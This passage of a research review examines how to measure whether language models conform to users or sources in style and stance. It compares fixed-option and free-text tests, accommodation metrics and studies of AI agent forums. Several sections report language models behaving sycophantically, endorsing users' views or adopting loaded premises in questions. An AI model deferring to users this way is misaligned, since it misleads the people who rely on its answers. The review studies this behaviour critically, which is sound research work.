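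Similarity scores need a better baseline than randomly paired responses. Jiang and colleagues give a reference range of 0.1 to 0.2 for such pairs but note that it is not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead looked at responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8, a threshold for convergence in the original study.

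Some homogeneity remains after this comparison, because the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. It is unclear whether people's answers would be more varied, since "Time is a river" is an old human metaphor and there is no matched set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect some, but did not use it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

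*Artificial Hivemind* also reports scores that are more relevant to style. Two responses to different requests scored 0.111 if the same model wrote both and 0.109 if different models did. A model's habits of wording and tone therefore contributed almost nothing to the score, at least where the topics differed. They may contribute more when two responses share a topic, but the data don't show whether they do. As it stands, the paper is better evidence of similar content than of similar style.

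### Sorting in forums of AI agents

A group can also become more alike over time without any member changing. If half the members of a forum write tersely and the chatty half leave, the forum becomes terser. Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post instead of people, is a large example. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed 42 of its forums for 18 weeks and calculated the average similarity among each forum's posts every week. Similarity rose in 23 forums, 12 of them by a statistically significant amount, and fell significantly in eight others.

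Li and colleagues tested whether the rise in 12 forums came from members adopting a common way of writing. They repeated the analysis with only the agents that had had the most time to adapt, those active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. None of the 12 forums showed a significant rise among these agents.

Newcomers' first posts were already more similar to the forum they joined (0.47 on average) than to another forum chosen at random (0.34). Agents whose posts were closer to the forum's average stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks against 3.4. Li and colleagues conclude that the forums converged through sorting, meaning that similar agents arrived and dissimilar ones left.

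Sorting explains these data well, but the agents probably sorted by topic more than style. The study used an embedding that mostly captures meaning. The forum with the steepest rise was about USDC, a digital currency, and an agent that writes about USDC will be close to that forum in the embedding whatever its tone. When Li and colleagues divided each forum's posts into topics, similarity rose in 103 of 170 topic groups, but only 27 of the 170 trends were significant. The agents' standing instructions were not public, so some owners may have chosen both the topic and the forum.

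An earlier study of the same site, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), tested whether an agent's posts became more similar to another agent's post after it commented on that post. They did not, compared with a randomly chosen post from the same day. This held for meaning and for short sequences of words, which are somewhat closer to style. The result concerns only lasting change, because the post an agent had commented on may no longer have been in its prompt when it wrote its next one.

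Shared authorship can also make groups look alike. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a program to guess which of five forums a text came from. It was right 60.3 percent of the time on Moltbook and 74.1 percent on Reddit, where people write the posts. Much of the apparent sameness on Moltbook came from agents who posted in more than one of the five forums. A third of the Moltbook agents did this, compared with 0.5 percent of Reddit users. When Goyal and colleagues left those agents out, accuracy on Moltbook rose to 80.2 percent.

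### Style and content in a simulated society

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, score style and content separately, which neither Moltbook nor *Artificial Hivemind* does. They gave language models about 1,200 personas based on respondents to an international survey of values, and had the personas discuss social issues in pairs. For style, they had a judge model use 11 labels to mark what each utterance did in the conversation, and compared how often each label appeared for each persona. For content, they compared embeddings of what the personas said.

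The average similarity in style between GPT-4o personas was 0.86, higher than in a set of human conversations. Similarity in content was below 0.6 for every model, compared with 0.73 in the human conversations. Atif and colleagues describe this as convergence in style with dispersed content.

The pattern depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash was about as varied in style as the people were, and the small Gemma model, at 0.63, was more varied. The comparison covers everything each persona said and has no unexposed condition, so "convergence" here does not mean that the personas became more alike. All the personas in a simulation ran on one model with the same prompt template, so they may have shared a style before the first conversation. On this evidence, GPT-4o's result is homogeneity in style, and conformity may or may not have contributed to it.

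The contrast between style and content is also weaker than it looks from the scores of 0.86 for style and 0.6 for content. The two scores are not on a common scale, because the style score is based on 11 frequencies, none of which can be negative, and such a score tends to be high. Personas with different occupations also discussed different topics, which would make their content less similar in any case. When Atif and colleagues compared conversations on the same topic, content similarity rose above 0.75 for both GPT-4o and the people.

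Their measure also covers only part of what style usually means. Two personas could ask questions and raise objections equally often even if one wrote in short bullet points and the other in chatty prose.

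## What fixed options leave out

A fixed-option test records which option a model picked and nothing else about how it would have answered. The argument against using such tests to study stylistic conformity has four steps:

1. One option stands for many different texts.
2. Those texts can differ in style.
3. A source can therefore change the style of a model's answer without changing the option it picks.
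4. Choosing is a different task from composing, so the option a model picks may not predict even the stance of the text it writes.

The first three steps are only about style. The fourth is more ambitious because, if it holds, fixed-option tests may also mismeasure conformity in stance, which most of them are meant to measure.

### Narrower options

An experimenter can answer the first step by making the options narrower. An option that names a single word covers very few texts, which is why Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's test picked up changes in word choice. But their models only had to fill one blank in one sentence, and a whole reply has many features. With ten features that each come in two forms, such as bullets or prose, the experimenter would need 1,024 options to cover every combination. Survey researchers have a similar problem when they ask about occupations. An open question spares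 people an enormous list, as Ma, Cao and colleagues note in *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025).

The third step follows from the first two, but it establishes only a possibility. If style and choice always changed together, the choice would be a good enough indicator of both. Structural priming shows that they can change separately, because two sentences with the same content can have different effects on the structure of what comes next. Finding out how often this happens in ordinary replies requires measuring those replies.

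### Options that differ only in style

The second step faces a better objection. Options can be whole texts that say the same thing in different styles, and choosing between them is then a choice of style. The model doesn't even have to choose, because the experimenter can calculate how probable each text is as a continuation of the prompt. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) uses this method to test for structural priming. For a sentence that could have either of two structures, the first structure's share of the probability is

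*P*(first) ÷ [*P*(first) + *P*(second)].

The researchers compare this share after a sentence with the first structure and after one with the second.

Whole replies need a correction for length. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the small pieces that a model writes one at a time, so a long reply nearly always comes out less probable than a short one. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, use an average instead:

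*S*(reply) = (1/*N*) Σ log *P*(token | prompt and earlier tokens),

where *N* is the number of tokens. They prepared two replies to each prompt, one that endorsed the user's view and one that declined or disagreed, and counted the model as sycophantic if the endorsing reply scored higher.

The same calculation works for two replies that give the same advice in different styles. The scores below are invented, and a score closer to zero means a more probable reply.

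| The prompt contains | Business version | Chatty version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | −1.90 | −1.40 | −0.50 |
| The question and the business replies | −1.50 | −1.45 | −0.05 |

The business version's score rises by 0.45 relative to the chatty version's after the model reads the business replies. Shah's rule would not show this change, because the chatty version scores higher both times. An experimenter interested in style should therefore record the size of the difference. Averaging also has the drawback of removing most of the effect of length, which is part of style.

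A fixed-option test can measure stylistic conformity only in the styles the experimenter thought of beforehand. It also requires token probabilities, which commercial services rarely provide, as Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *GYROval*. Asking the model which of two replies it would send avoids that requirement, but the answer may depend on which reply comes first.

Another limitation is that the model might never write either text. Sinclair and colleagues used test sentences with an average probability of around 10⁻¹⁸. Even if a source made such a sentence a thousand times more probable, the model would still practically never produce it.

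Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, tested whether priming also appears in what models write. They had seven models complete sentence openings such as "The student sent the". The models rarely produced either of the two structures under study when no sentence came before the opening, but they produced a structure more often when the preceding sentence had it. Priming therefore affects the text models write as well as the probabilities they assign, at least for this pair of structures.

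The completions that reused the earlier sentence's structure also shared more of its words and meaning. A test with two prewritten sentences would not have shown this, because the researchers choose all the words. However, Pucci and colleagues' counts are rough. The program that labelled the structures was almost perfect on sentences built from templates, but when human annotators checked completions from one of the models, they confirmed only half of the program's labels for the structure in "gave a toy to a man".

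### Choosing and composing

The fourth step is a claim about what models do, so it needs evidence. Some comes from tests of knowledge, where a model may recognise a good answer that it failed to produce. *Chronologic* (2026) tests whether models can write historically plausible responses. The researchers took model-written answers that had scored below 0.5 and gave them back to the models as wrong options in multiple-choice questions. All the reasoning models could reject their own wrong answers.

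*LongAudioSpan* (2026) tests five models on the same questions about long recordings in both fixed-option and free-text formats. When a model picked the right option, its written answer to the same question scored 53.8 out of 100 on average, compared with 34.1 when it picked a wrong one. A randomly chosen written answer from the first group scores higher than one from the second about 65 percent of the time, where chance would give 50, so the choice predicts the text only weakly. These results are at most an analogy, because understanding a recording is very different from conforming to a source.

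Tests of values are closer, because they have no correct answers. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) presented 5,144 situations to 35 model configurations. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote their own. The researchers used each format to estimate how a model ranks ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. The typical correlation between rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free text, and 0.43 for ratings and free text. Rankings from a standard 40-item questionnaire had almost no correlation with those from free text (0.04, from 14 configurations).

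In one situation, the model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. When it chose between pairs of responses, a different response won all eight of its comparisons. The response GLM-4.7 wrote itself was about legal options, safety and regaining control.

These correlations probably understate the agreement between formats. The main program for detecting values found none in 47 percent of the written responses, and no configuration met the researchers' standard for coverage. A weak correlation may therefore reflect poor detection of values as well as a real difference between choosing an option and writing a response.

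The same study contains the best evidence against the fourth step. Chetvergov and colleagues later offered each model its own written response alongside the prepared ones, in both orders. They scored each comparison +1 if the model chose its own response both times, −1 if it chose the prepared one both times, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. The median was 0.79 across the 17 configurations with enough usable data, so models usually chose their own response when it was offered. Part of the mismatch between formats may therefore come from options that leave out the model's own answer. But the prepared responses also differed from the model's in wording, so some of this preference may be for a familiar style.

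This is compatible with the *Chronologic* result. Some answers to a history question are better than others, and a model can pick a better one when it sees it, but a dilemma about values may have no better answer than the one the model wrote.

Research on political leaning gives a mixed picture too. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) asked 11 older models in ten different ways to respond to political statements. One way asked for a rating from 1 to 5, and the others left the answer open. Asking for a rating changed the measured leaning far more than the other changes of wording did, but in no consistent direction. A program sorted the open answers into agreement, disagreement and so on, and the researchers dropped about a third of the data because the program was unsure, which left the clearer open answers.

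Adding a neutral option can change the results of a fixed-option test. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the preferences that models state with those that their choices reveal. The two matched better when models could stay neutral in stating preferences but still had to make the choices. When they could stay neutral in both, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Some differences between fixed-option and free-text results may therefore arise because free text lets the model decline to take a side, which a fixed-option test can also allow.

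Didenko and colleagues review the wider dispute and find that published results conflict. One study found that models' choices become nearly random after correction for the order and labels of the options. Another found stronger effects of culture without fixed options, and a third found fairly consistent results with and without them.

### The same political signals in both formats

The most direct comparison for conformity is a test called POLI-SHIFT. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models about ten contentious political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They varied the questions in two ways:

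- **Contested wording.** Two versions ask the same question in the vocabulary of opposite sides. One asks whether Britain should give military aid to "the Ukrainian government" after Russia's "unprovoked invasion", the other whether it should aid "the Kiev regime" after the "special military operation".
- **Loaded premises.** The question contains a claim that one side would make, for instance that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, or that immigration lowers wages.

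In the fixed-option format, the model agreed or disagreed with a statement on a five-point scale. In the free-text format, it wrote up to 50 words, and three judge models placed the answer on a five-point scale of the same kind. The judges did not know which model had written it or which version of the question it had seen. Each answer's score was the median of the three. The effect of a signal is

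*F* = (mean score after one side's version) − (mean score after the other side's version),

with the sign set so that a positive number means movement toward the side that the question signalled. The source is the user, whose question carries the signal, and as in the paired test for style, both conditions are exposed.

The two formats agreed moderately. Among the seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, scores for matched questions correlated at *r* = 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6 percent of cases. Chance variation in either score would lower the correlation, so the underlying agreement is probably somewhat higher. But even unrelated scores would fall on the same side fairly often if most answers leaned one way.

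Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had predicted, before collecting any data, that free text would show stronger effects. The average effects across the ten models, in points on the five-point scale, were:

| Signal | Fixed options | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Contested wording | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Loaded premise | 0.73 | 1.55 |

Contested wording had a larger effect with fixed options than in free text in nine of the ten models, while loaded premises had a larger effect in free text in eight. In Command A, for example, contested wording moved answers by 1.19 points with fixed options and 0.65 in free text, while loaded premises moved them by 0.37 points with fixed options and 1.81 in free text.

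The format also affects which models appear to conform most. Ranking the ten models by their published effects gives similar orders in the two formats for contested wording, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. For premises, the correlation is about −0.6. Qwen 3.6 27B, for example, had the largest premise effect with fixed options and the second smallest in free text.

Much of the difference for premises may come from how the researchers phrased the questions. With fixed options, the model could disagree that immigration takes jobs from American workers. In free text, it was asked how immigration does so, and a model that answers the question as asked will explain the claim. With only 50 words, it also has little room to dispute it. The fixed-option result also has a problem, because some models tended to agree with statements from both sides, and these cases accounted for 38 percent of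 the premise effect among the open-weight models. The wording comparison is cleaner, since the questions in both formats were the same except for the loaded terms.

### Reversals and the judges

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also counted how often a change of wording alone moved a model from one side of an issue to the other. These reversals were less common in free text, but the size of the difference depended on the judge. Used alone, the three judges gave reversal rates of 7.8, 8.4 and 20.5 percent for the open-weight models, with the highest rate coming from Llama 4 Scout.

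| Models | Fixed options | Free text, median of three judges | Free text, Llama 4 Scout alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight | 24.0% | 9.8% | 20.5% |
| Three closed-source | 7.3% | 1.2% | 11.3% |

With Llama 4 Scout as the only judge, the gap between formats nearly disappears for the open-weight models and changes direction for the closed-source ones. A reversal depends on whether an answer falls just to one side of neutral, so a judge slightly less inclined to call answers neutral will find many more reversals. The average effects are much steadier. Using a single judge changed them by only 0.09 points on average, and they all stayed positive.

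Some reversals are also due to chance. Qwen 3.6 27B answered each fixed-option question on contested wording five times in identical form, and its answers were on both sides of neutral for 10.9 percent of the questions.

To check the judges, three members of the research team rated 200 of the written answers. Their median rating correlated with the judges' median at *r* = 0.85. The medians were within one point of each other for 95.0 percent of answers and on the same side for 80.5 percent. This supports the average effects well but the reversal rates less well, since the human raters and the judges put about one answer in five on different sides. All 200 answers came from open-weight models. The judges agreed with one another much less about the closed-source models, so the check covers only the answers that were easier to judge.

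Free text showed less conformity than fixed options did for wording and more for premises, though part of the difference for premises probably comes from how the researchers asked the question.

Collecting free text doesn't by itself measure style either. The judges in POLI-SHIFT scored only each answer's stance, from 1 to 5. Suppose a model supports the same border policy in both versions, but writes "illegal immigrants" after one and "undocumented migrants" after the other. Its word choice has conformed, but both answers would get the same score. All three replies in the washing-machine example would get the same score too. Counting each side's terms in the existing answers would measure conformity in word choice.

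### The case for fixed options

Researchers often have good reasons to choose fixed options. Shah and colleagues compared sycophancy across 38 languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, which hardly appear in the data used to train models to follow instructions. A model may write ungrammatical or confused text in such languages, making it hard for a rater to tell agreement from incoherence. The researchers avoided this problem by scoring prewritten replies, so the models wrote nothing during the test. All six models they tested were more sycophantic in these languages than in well-represented ones, by 11.1 to 36.4 percentage points.

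Poor comprehension can still distort the results, even though the method removes the effect of poor writing. A model with poor comprehension of Lao may assign probabilities based on which reply has more common words or a smoother translation. Its measured rate of agreement with the user could then approach or exceed 50 percent without any deference to the user. Scoring the same two replies after a prompt that omits the user's opinion would show how much of the preference exists without it.

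The other main reason is distrust of judge models. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find inconsistencies in scientific papers, such as a figure that contradicts the text. It uses multiple choice to get reliable and reproducible scores. To check that choice, the researchers also had eight models write open answers and three judge models score them. The judges' scores and rankings differed, and repeated scoring of the same answer could give different results. The paper also reports that judges favoured models from their own family. When the judges could see the relevant part of the scientific paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself first and GPT-5 second, while GPT-5 ranked them the other way round. Without that part, both judges put GPT-5 first, so the favouritism was not consistent.

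In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right description of the inconsistency from a fixed set of options 57.6 percent of the time without seeing any of the paper, when guessing would give 25 percent. It was apparently using cues such as the length and phrasing of the options. When the researchers rewrote every option in the same data format, JSON, the model's accuracy without the paper fell to 34.0 percent.

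In a conformity test, the style of an option can influence which one a model picks. Suppose three peers reply in clipped bullet points and one of the options is also clipped. A model that picks it may be matching the peers' style, but the test would record a change of stance. Writing all the options in a uniform style would prevent this, but would also remove style from the test.

The order of the options also affects the result. Chetvergov and colleagues found a significant position effect in all 18 configurations with enough data, toward the first option in ten and the second in eight. Presenting every pair in both orders corrects for most of this effect but doubles the number of runs.

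Fixed options can lose data too. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues ran a further test, with fixed options only, in which the user described themselves before asking a question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for 59 percent of these prompts, even after repeated attempts. Most of its other responses were overviews of the issue with no rating. They were more common when the user was conservative (47 percent) than liberal (37 percent), and the researchers had to leave the model out of that analysis. In free text, an overview that avoids taking a side is a good answer, and its tone might well differ from one user to the next.

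### What survey researchers do

Survey researchers have weighed the same trade-off for decades. Closed questions are easy to score and compare, but they push people into categories that someone else chose. Open questions steer people less and reveal answers that nobody anticipated, but they also produce more refusals and "don't know" answers, and someone has to categorize the replies afterwards.

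Ma and colleagues argue that researchers who use language models to simulate public opinion should ask more open questions. They found that only 11 of 53 such studies included any open text, and four relied mainly on it. Some benefits of open questions, such as keeping a bored respondent engaged, apply only to people. But with both people and models, open questions allow answers the researcher didn't anticipate and avoid imposing categories. These benefits matter most for style, because an experimenter can't easily guess which features a model will pick up from a source.

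Survey researchers also use open questions in pretests to find out how people understand a question before fixing its wording. An experimenter studying style could likewise collect free replies after each source, see which features change, and then write paired replies that differ in those features. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did something similar for single words when they let each model fill in the blanks freely before they drew up its options.

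## Measuring style in the text

Many methods for scoring the style of free text come from research on accommodation, the way people adjust to each other's speech.

### Accommodation between people

In the 1970s, the social psychologists Giles, Taylor and Bourhis founded speech accommodation theory. According to Montgomery College's *Communication Accommodation Theory*, they thought that sociolinguists described how speech varies without explaining it. Their theory's main hypothesis is that people in conversation come to communicate more alike. *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais, 2011) cites studies that found this in posture, pauses, nodding and utterance length. The proposed motives include being understood more easily and winning approval. People can also diverge, as in one cited study where women talking to men matched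 the men's pauses more closely but became less like them in laughter.

Some accommodation changes only the wording. *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, 2011) describes an experiment in which researchers phoned shops and asked, "At what time does your shop close?" The shopkeepers were more likely to answer "At five o'clock" than "five o'clock", though both give the same information.

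Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee tested whether such matching needs a social motive by examining about 220,000 exchanges from the scripts of 617 films. The characters matched each other on all nine classes of function words studied, though less than Twitter users did. A screenwriter gains no approval from the character who hears a line, so matching seems to be part of how people expect dialogue to sound. A language model trained on dialogue could learn the same pattern.

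Most of this research counts function words, because people use them whatever the topic. *Language Style Matching Predicts Relationship Initiation and Stability* (Ireland, Slatcher and colleagues, 2011) adds that these words are short, frequent and nearly meaningless outside a sentence, and that people process them largely without awareness. Function words make up about 0.05 percent of English vocabulary but an estimated 55 percent of the words people use. The program LIWC counts them using fixed lists of articles, prepositions, negations and other classes.

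### Language style matching

The simplest measure, language style matching, compares how often two texts use one class of words. If *a* and *b* are the two rates, the score is

1 − |*a* − *b*| ÷ (*a* + *b*).

Suppose that 6 percent of the words in one text and 8 percent in the other are articles. The score is 1 − 2/14, or 0.86. It is 1 when the rates are equal and 0 when only one text has any articles. Researchers usually calculate a score for each word class and average them.

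The measure first became known for predicting attraction between people. In transcripts of 40 speed dates, Ireland and colleagues found that both people wanted further contact in 33.3 percent of the pairs with above-median scores and 9.1 percent of the other pairs.

The score depends on the gap between the two rates relative to their size. Rates of 1 and 2 percent give a score of 0.67, while rates of 6 and 8 percent give 0.86, even though the second gap is twice as large. Scores for short texts are erratic because a ten-word reply may contain no articles by chance. If neither text contains an article, the formula divides zero by zero, and the researcher has to choose a score. Choosing a perfect score counts the shared absence of articles as a match in style.

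Style matching is also symmetric, so swapping *a* and *b* leaves the score unchanged. If a user and a model end up at 8 and 6 percent, the score is 0.86 whether the model moved toward the user or the user toward the model. The score therefore cannot show which side adapted in a live conversation. This is not a problem in an experiment where the source is a fixed text in the prompt, because only the model's output can change.

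### The coordination measure

To show who follows whom, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues compare each message with the reply to it. A text has a style marker if it contains at least one word of the class. The score is

coordination = *P*(reply has marker | message has marker) − *P*(reply has marker).

The first term is the share of replies that contain the marker, counting only replies to messages that also contain it. The second is the same share for all replies. The table below uses invented data on negations ("not", "never" and so on) in a long exchange between a user and a model.

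| | Replies with a negation, after a message with one | After a message without one | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model replies to the user | 30 of 40 (75%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| The user replies to the model | 27 of 60 (45%) | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

The model's coordination toward the user is 75 − 60 = 15 percentage points, and the user's toward the model is 45 − 40 = 5, so the model follows the user more than the reverse. Style matching would give the pair a single score, which would hide this difference.

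The measure also excludes a mismatch that shouldn't count. A message that says only "What?" has no article, but a reply with an article is hardly a refusal to adapt. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee point out that a correlation would count that reply as a mismatch.

Testing theories about status requires measuring who adapts to whom, which a symmetric score cannot show. *Echoes of power* (2011), for example, tests the hypothesis that people coordinate more toward someone with more power than they have. On Twitter, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found almost no relation between influence over another user's style and rough signs of status such as the number of followers. They did find coordination on 13 of the 14 word classes they focused on, the exception being words such as "you", which refer to a different person for each speaker. They also report that one user in a pair tends to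 accommodate more than the other, but this result is weaker than it looks because they compared the higher of two estimates with the lower, and those would differ by chance alone.

Coordination scores have a less obvious property that affects comparisons between models and users. The formula is equivalent to

(share of messages without the marker) × (rate after messages with it − rate after messages without it).

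In the table, this gives 0.60 × 25 = 15 points for the model and 0.40 × 12.5 = 5 points for the user. The model's use of negations depends on the preceding message twice as strongly as the user's does, but its score is three times as high. The user's score is lower partly because the model's messages contain negations more often than the user's do. Someone who replies to messages that nearly always contain the marker will score close to zero, however strongly they respond to it.

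### Models in other people's conversations

*Do language models accommodate their users?* applies style matching to existing conversations from everyday dialogues by English learners, film scripts and radio interviews. A model read the first five turns and then took over one speaker's part, while the other speaker's lines stayed the same. The researchers tested 16 models: four sizes each of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, before and after training to follow instructions.

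They compared each reply with the turn before it, using two baselines. The human baseline is the line the original speaker gave at that point, and the random baseline is a line from elsewhere in the same collection. Sixteen models and three collections make 48 settings. The table shows the percentage of settings in which the model matched the previous turn significantly more than each baseline did.

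| Feature | More than random lines | More than the human speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 81% | 62.5% |
| Function words | 38–88%, depending on the class | 10–56%, depending on the class |
| Proper nouns | 100% | 35% |
| Words repeated from the previous turn | 85% | 79% |

The human column is a better comparison for the model's replies than the random lines are. A random line is usually about something else, so a model's reply about a hotel breakfast will share more words with the previous turn than a random line does, even if the model isn't adapting at all. The human speaker was answering the same turn as the model, so their replies are more likely to be about the same topic.

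The last row of the table comes from a measure that the paper calls token novelty, the share of a reply's words that are new. Lower novelty means more matching. The printed formula, however, is

|*w*ₜ ∩ *w*ₜ₋₁| ÷ |*w*ₜ|,

where *w*ₜ is the set of words in the reply and *w*ₜ₋₁ the set in the previous turn. This gives overlap, the opposite of novelty. If a reply has ten different words and three come from the previous turn, the formula gives 0.3, while the novelty is 0.7. The published results are evidently novelty scores, since random lines score higher than human replies (0.79 against 0.76 in the everyday dialogues).

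The percentages for length are doubtful. For all 16 models, the published length scores for the radio interviews are identical to those for the film scripts. The researchers also limited replies to 40 tokens, while turns in the interviews average 48.

Some of the matching on function words occurs because the models seldom use certain words. Models without instruction training matched people's quantifiers, such as "few" and "much", better than human speakers did, but only 27 percent of the preceding turns contained a quantifier. The largest Llama model without this training used fewer quantifiers than people did, by a similar margin whether or not the preceding turn had one, so it matched the many turns that had none. This is little sign that the model conformed to the preceding turn, and a coordination score would probably distinguish such similarity from conformity.

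Instruction-trained models, which are closer to the chatbots people use, generally matched the previous turn less than other models did. Proper nouns were an exception, since these models repeated names more often than people did. On most measures, a model's first reply resembled the earlier turns of the speaker it had replaced more than those of the other speaker, and the same was true of the human replies. Some of the similarity between a reply and a conversation therefore comes from continuing one speaker's part, which comparing the reply with the whole conversation would not show.

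The researchers suspect that models match style because they learned from documents that each keep to one style, often the work of a single author. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it would explain why models match more strongly before instruction training.

### Real conversations with ChatGPT

Blevins later used the coordination measure on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, with up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages. Two collections of conversations between people, everyday dialogues and technical support for the Ubuntu operating system, served as a comparison. The English averages were:

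| | ChatGPT toward users | Users toward ChatGPT | People toward people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | .068 | .035 | .020 to .036 |
| Frequent nouns | .442 | .141 | .103 to .132 |

Users coordinated with ChatGPT about as much as people did with one another. ChatGPT's average was higher than its users' in all eight languages. The gap was wider for nouns than for function words. ChatGPT's average for function words ranged from .048 in Portuguese to .135 in Italian, but these figures are not directly comparable because the word lists differ between languages. The Italian average covers only five classes, and the same five would average .086 in English.

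ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in these conversations. The results are good evidence about those models, but newer ones may behave differently.

The noun scores probably reflect topic more than style. Blevins used the 100 most frequent nouns that had at least one synonym, so that each noun could be a choice of wording. But the English list includes "code", "game", "file" and "student". A reply to someone who asks for help with code will almost certainly repeat "code", and no synonym would do as well.

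Negations have a similar problem. If a user writes that a program does not start, a helpful reply may well need the word "not". Negations score .213 for the model and .081 for users, and they make up about a third of the model's total across the nine English classes. Without them, both averages fall and the gap narrows, but the model still scores higher, at .050 against .029 for users.

### How length affects coordination

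A text has a marker if the marker occurs in it at least once, so longer texts have more markers. This can produce coordination even when a writer pays no attention to the marker.

Suppose every word has a 1 percent chance of being a negation. A 50-word text then contains at least one negation 39 percent of the time, and a 200-word text 87 percent of the time. Suppose also that half of all messages have 50 words and receive 50-word replies, while the other half have 200 words and receive 200-word replies. Overall, 63 percent of replies contain a negation. Among replies to messages with a negation, the figure is 72 percent, because those messages are more often long. The coordination score is about .09, higher than ChatGPT's average of .068, although nobody in this example adapted their use of negations. The replies may have adapted in length, or longer questions may just need longer answers.

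Message length also complicates the comparison between ChatGPT and its users. Long replies nearly always contain an article or a preposition. If ChatGPT writes more than its users, as chatbots usually do, few of its messages lack these markers, which pushes the users' scores toward zero. Long replies also limit ChatGPT's own score, because a marker that appears in almost every reply can't become much more frequent. These effects change the gap between the scores in opposite directions, so it is unclear whether the published gap is too large or too small.

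The comparison with conversations between people has the same weakness. The English ChatGPT conversations average about 2,560 tokens, and the Ubuntu conversations average 240 with the same number of turns. Experimenters could avoid most of the problem by counting markers per hundred words and comparing texts of similar length.

Differences between conversations may also raise the scores, because some conversations may call for more negations or pronouns from both sides. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues calculated coordination separately for each pair of users, so that people who already wrote alike would not appear to be adapting. They excluded pairs with fewer than ten relevant exchanges. The ChatGPT conversations have at most ten exchanges each, and Blevins averages over all turns in the sample.

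### Style embeddings

Function words miss bullets, punctuation and much of what a reader would call tone. One way to cover more is to describe each text by several features at once. Brandt (2025), in *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots*, uses eight:

- informality
- sentiment
- sentence length
- readability
- the share of function words
- social, emotional and "thinking" words, counted separately

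The result is a list of eight numbers for each message. To compare two lists *u* and *v*, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ *uᵢvᵢ* ÷ (√Σ *uᵢ*² × √Σ *vᵢ*²).

The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Brandt measures each feature as a departure from the chatbot's usual style. Suppose the only features are informality and sentence length, and a user's message is at (2, −1), which means it is much more informal than usual and has somewhat shorter sentences. A reply at (1, −0.5) has a cosine of 1 with that message, although it departs only half as far from the usual style. A high cosine therefore doesn't mean the model fully adopted the user's style. In Brandt's system, the prompt also tells the chatbot how to adapt, so the scores partly measure how well it follows instructions.

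A style embedding works in a similar way, but a neural network learns the numbers. There are few large collections of text labelled by style, so researchers usually train the network on authorship, assuming that one person's texts tend to be alike in style. In one common method, the network reads a text, another text by the same author, and a third by someone else. Training reduces

max(0, *d*(text, same author) − *d*(text, other author) + *m*),

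where *d* is the distance between two embeddings and *m* is a margin, for example 0.5. If the distances are 0.3 and 0.6, the result is 0.2, and training pushes the other author's text further away. At 0.3 and 0.9 the result is 0, so there is nothing left to correct.

The network can tell two authors apart by topic if their texts come from unrelated discussions, as *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) explains. To limit this, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, compared each text with one by a different author from the same Reddit conversation and one by the same author, usually from a different conversation. Topic was then a poor guide to authorship, so the network had to rely more on style.

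A more direct method is to write the training examples. *StyleDistance* (2024) used a language model to produce sets of near-exact paraphrases in different styles, so only style can distinguish the texts in each set.

In *Style or Content?* (2026), researchers trained programs to tell styles apart and varied how much content the training texts in different styles shared. They tested whether the resulting embeddings could still be used to find texts with matching content. Accuracy was above 0.7 when the styles had shared no content in training and below 0.1 when they had shared all of it. The programs still classified style accurately.

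### Topic in style embeddings

Training on matched content reduces the influence of topic on an embedding but may not remove it. Using texts from the same conversation controls for topic only roughly. Wegmann and colleagues point out that one person may write "my husband" and another "my wife" in the same conversation, which distinguishes the two writers without any difference in style.

They tested their embedding in two ways. In the matched test, the embedding had to pair two sentences that said the same thing in different styles with two other sentences, on another subject, that differed in the same way. Content could not help. In the competing test, it had to choose which of two sentences was closer to a given one: a sentence in the same style with different content, or a paraphrase in a different style. Guessing would give 50 percent in both tests. For the best method, the results were:

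| Style difference | Correct in the matched test | Correct in the competing test |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or informal | 81% | 69% |
| Complex or simple | 59% | 24% |
| Digits in place of letters, as in "nb3r" | 65% | 3% |
| Contractions or full forms | 99% | 4% |

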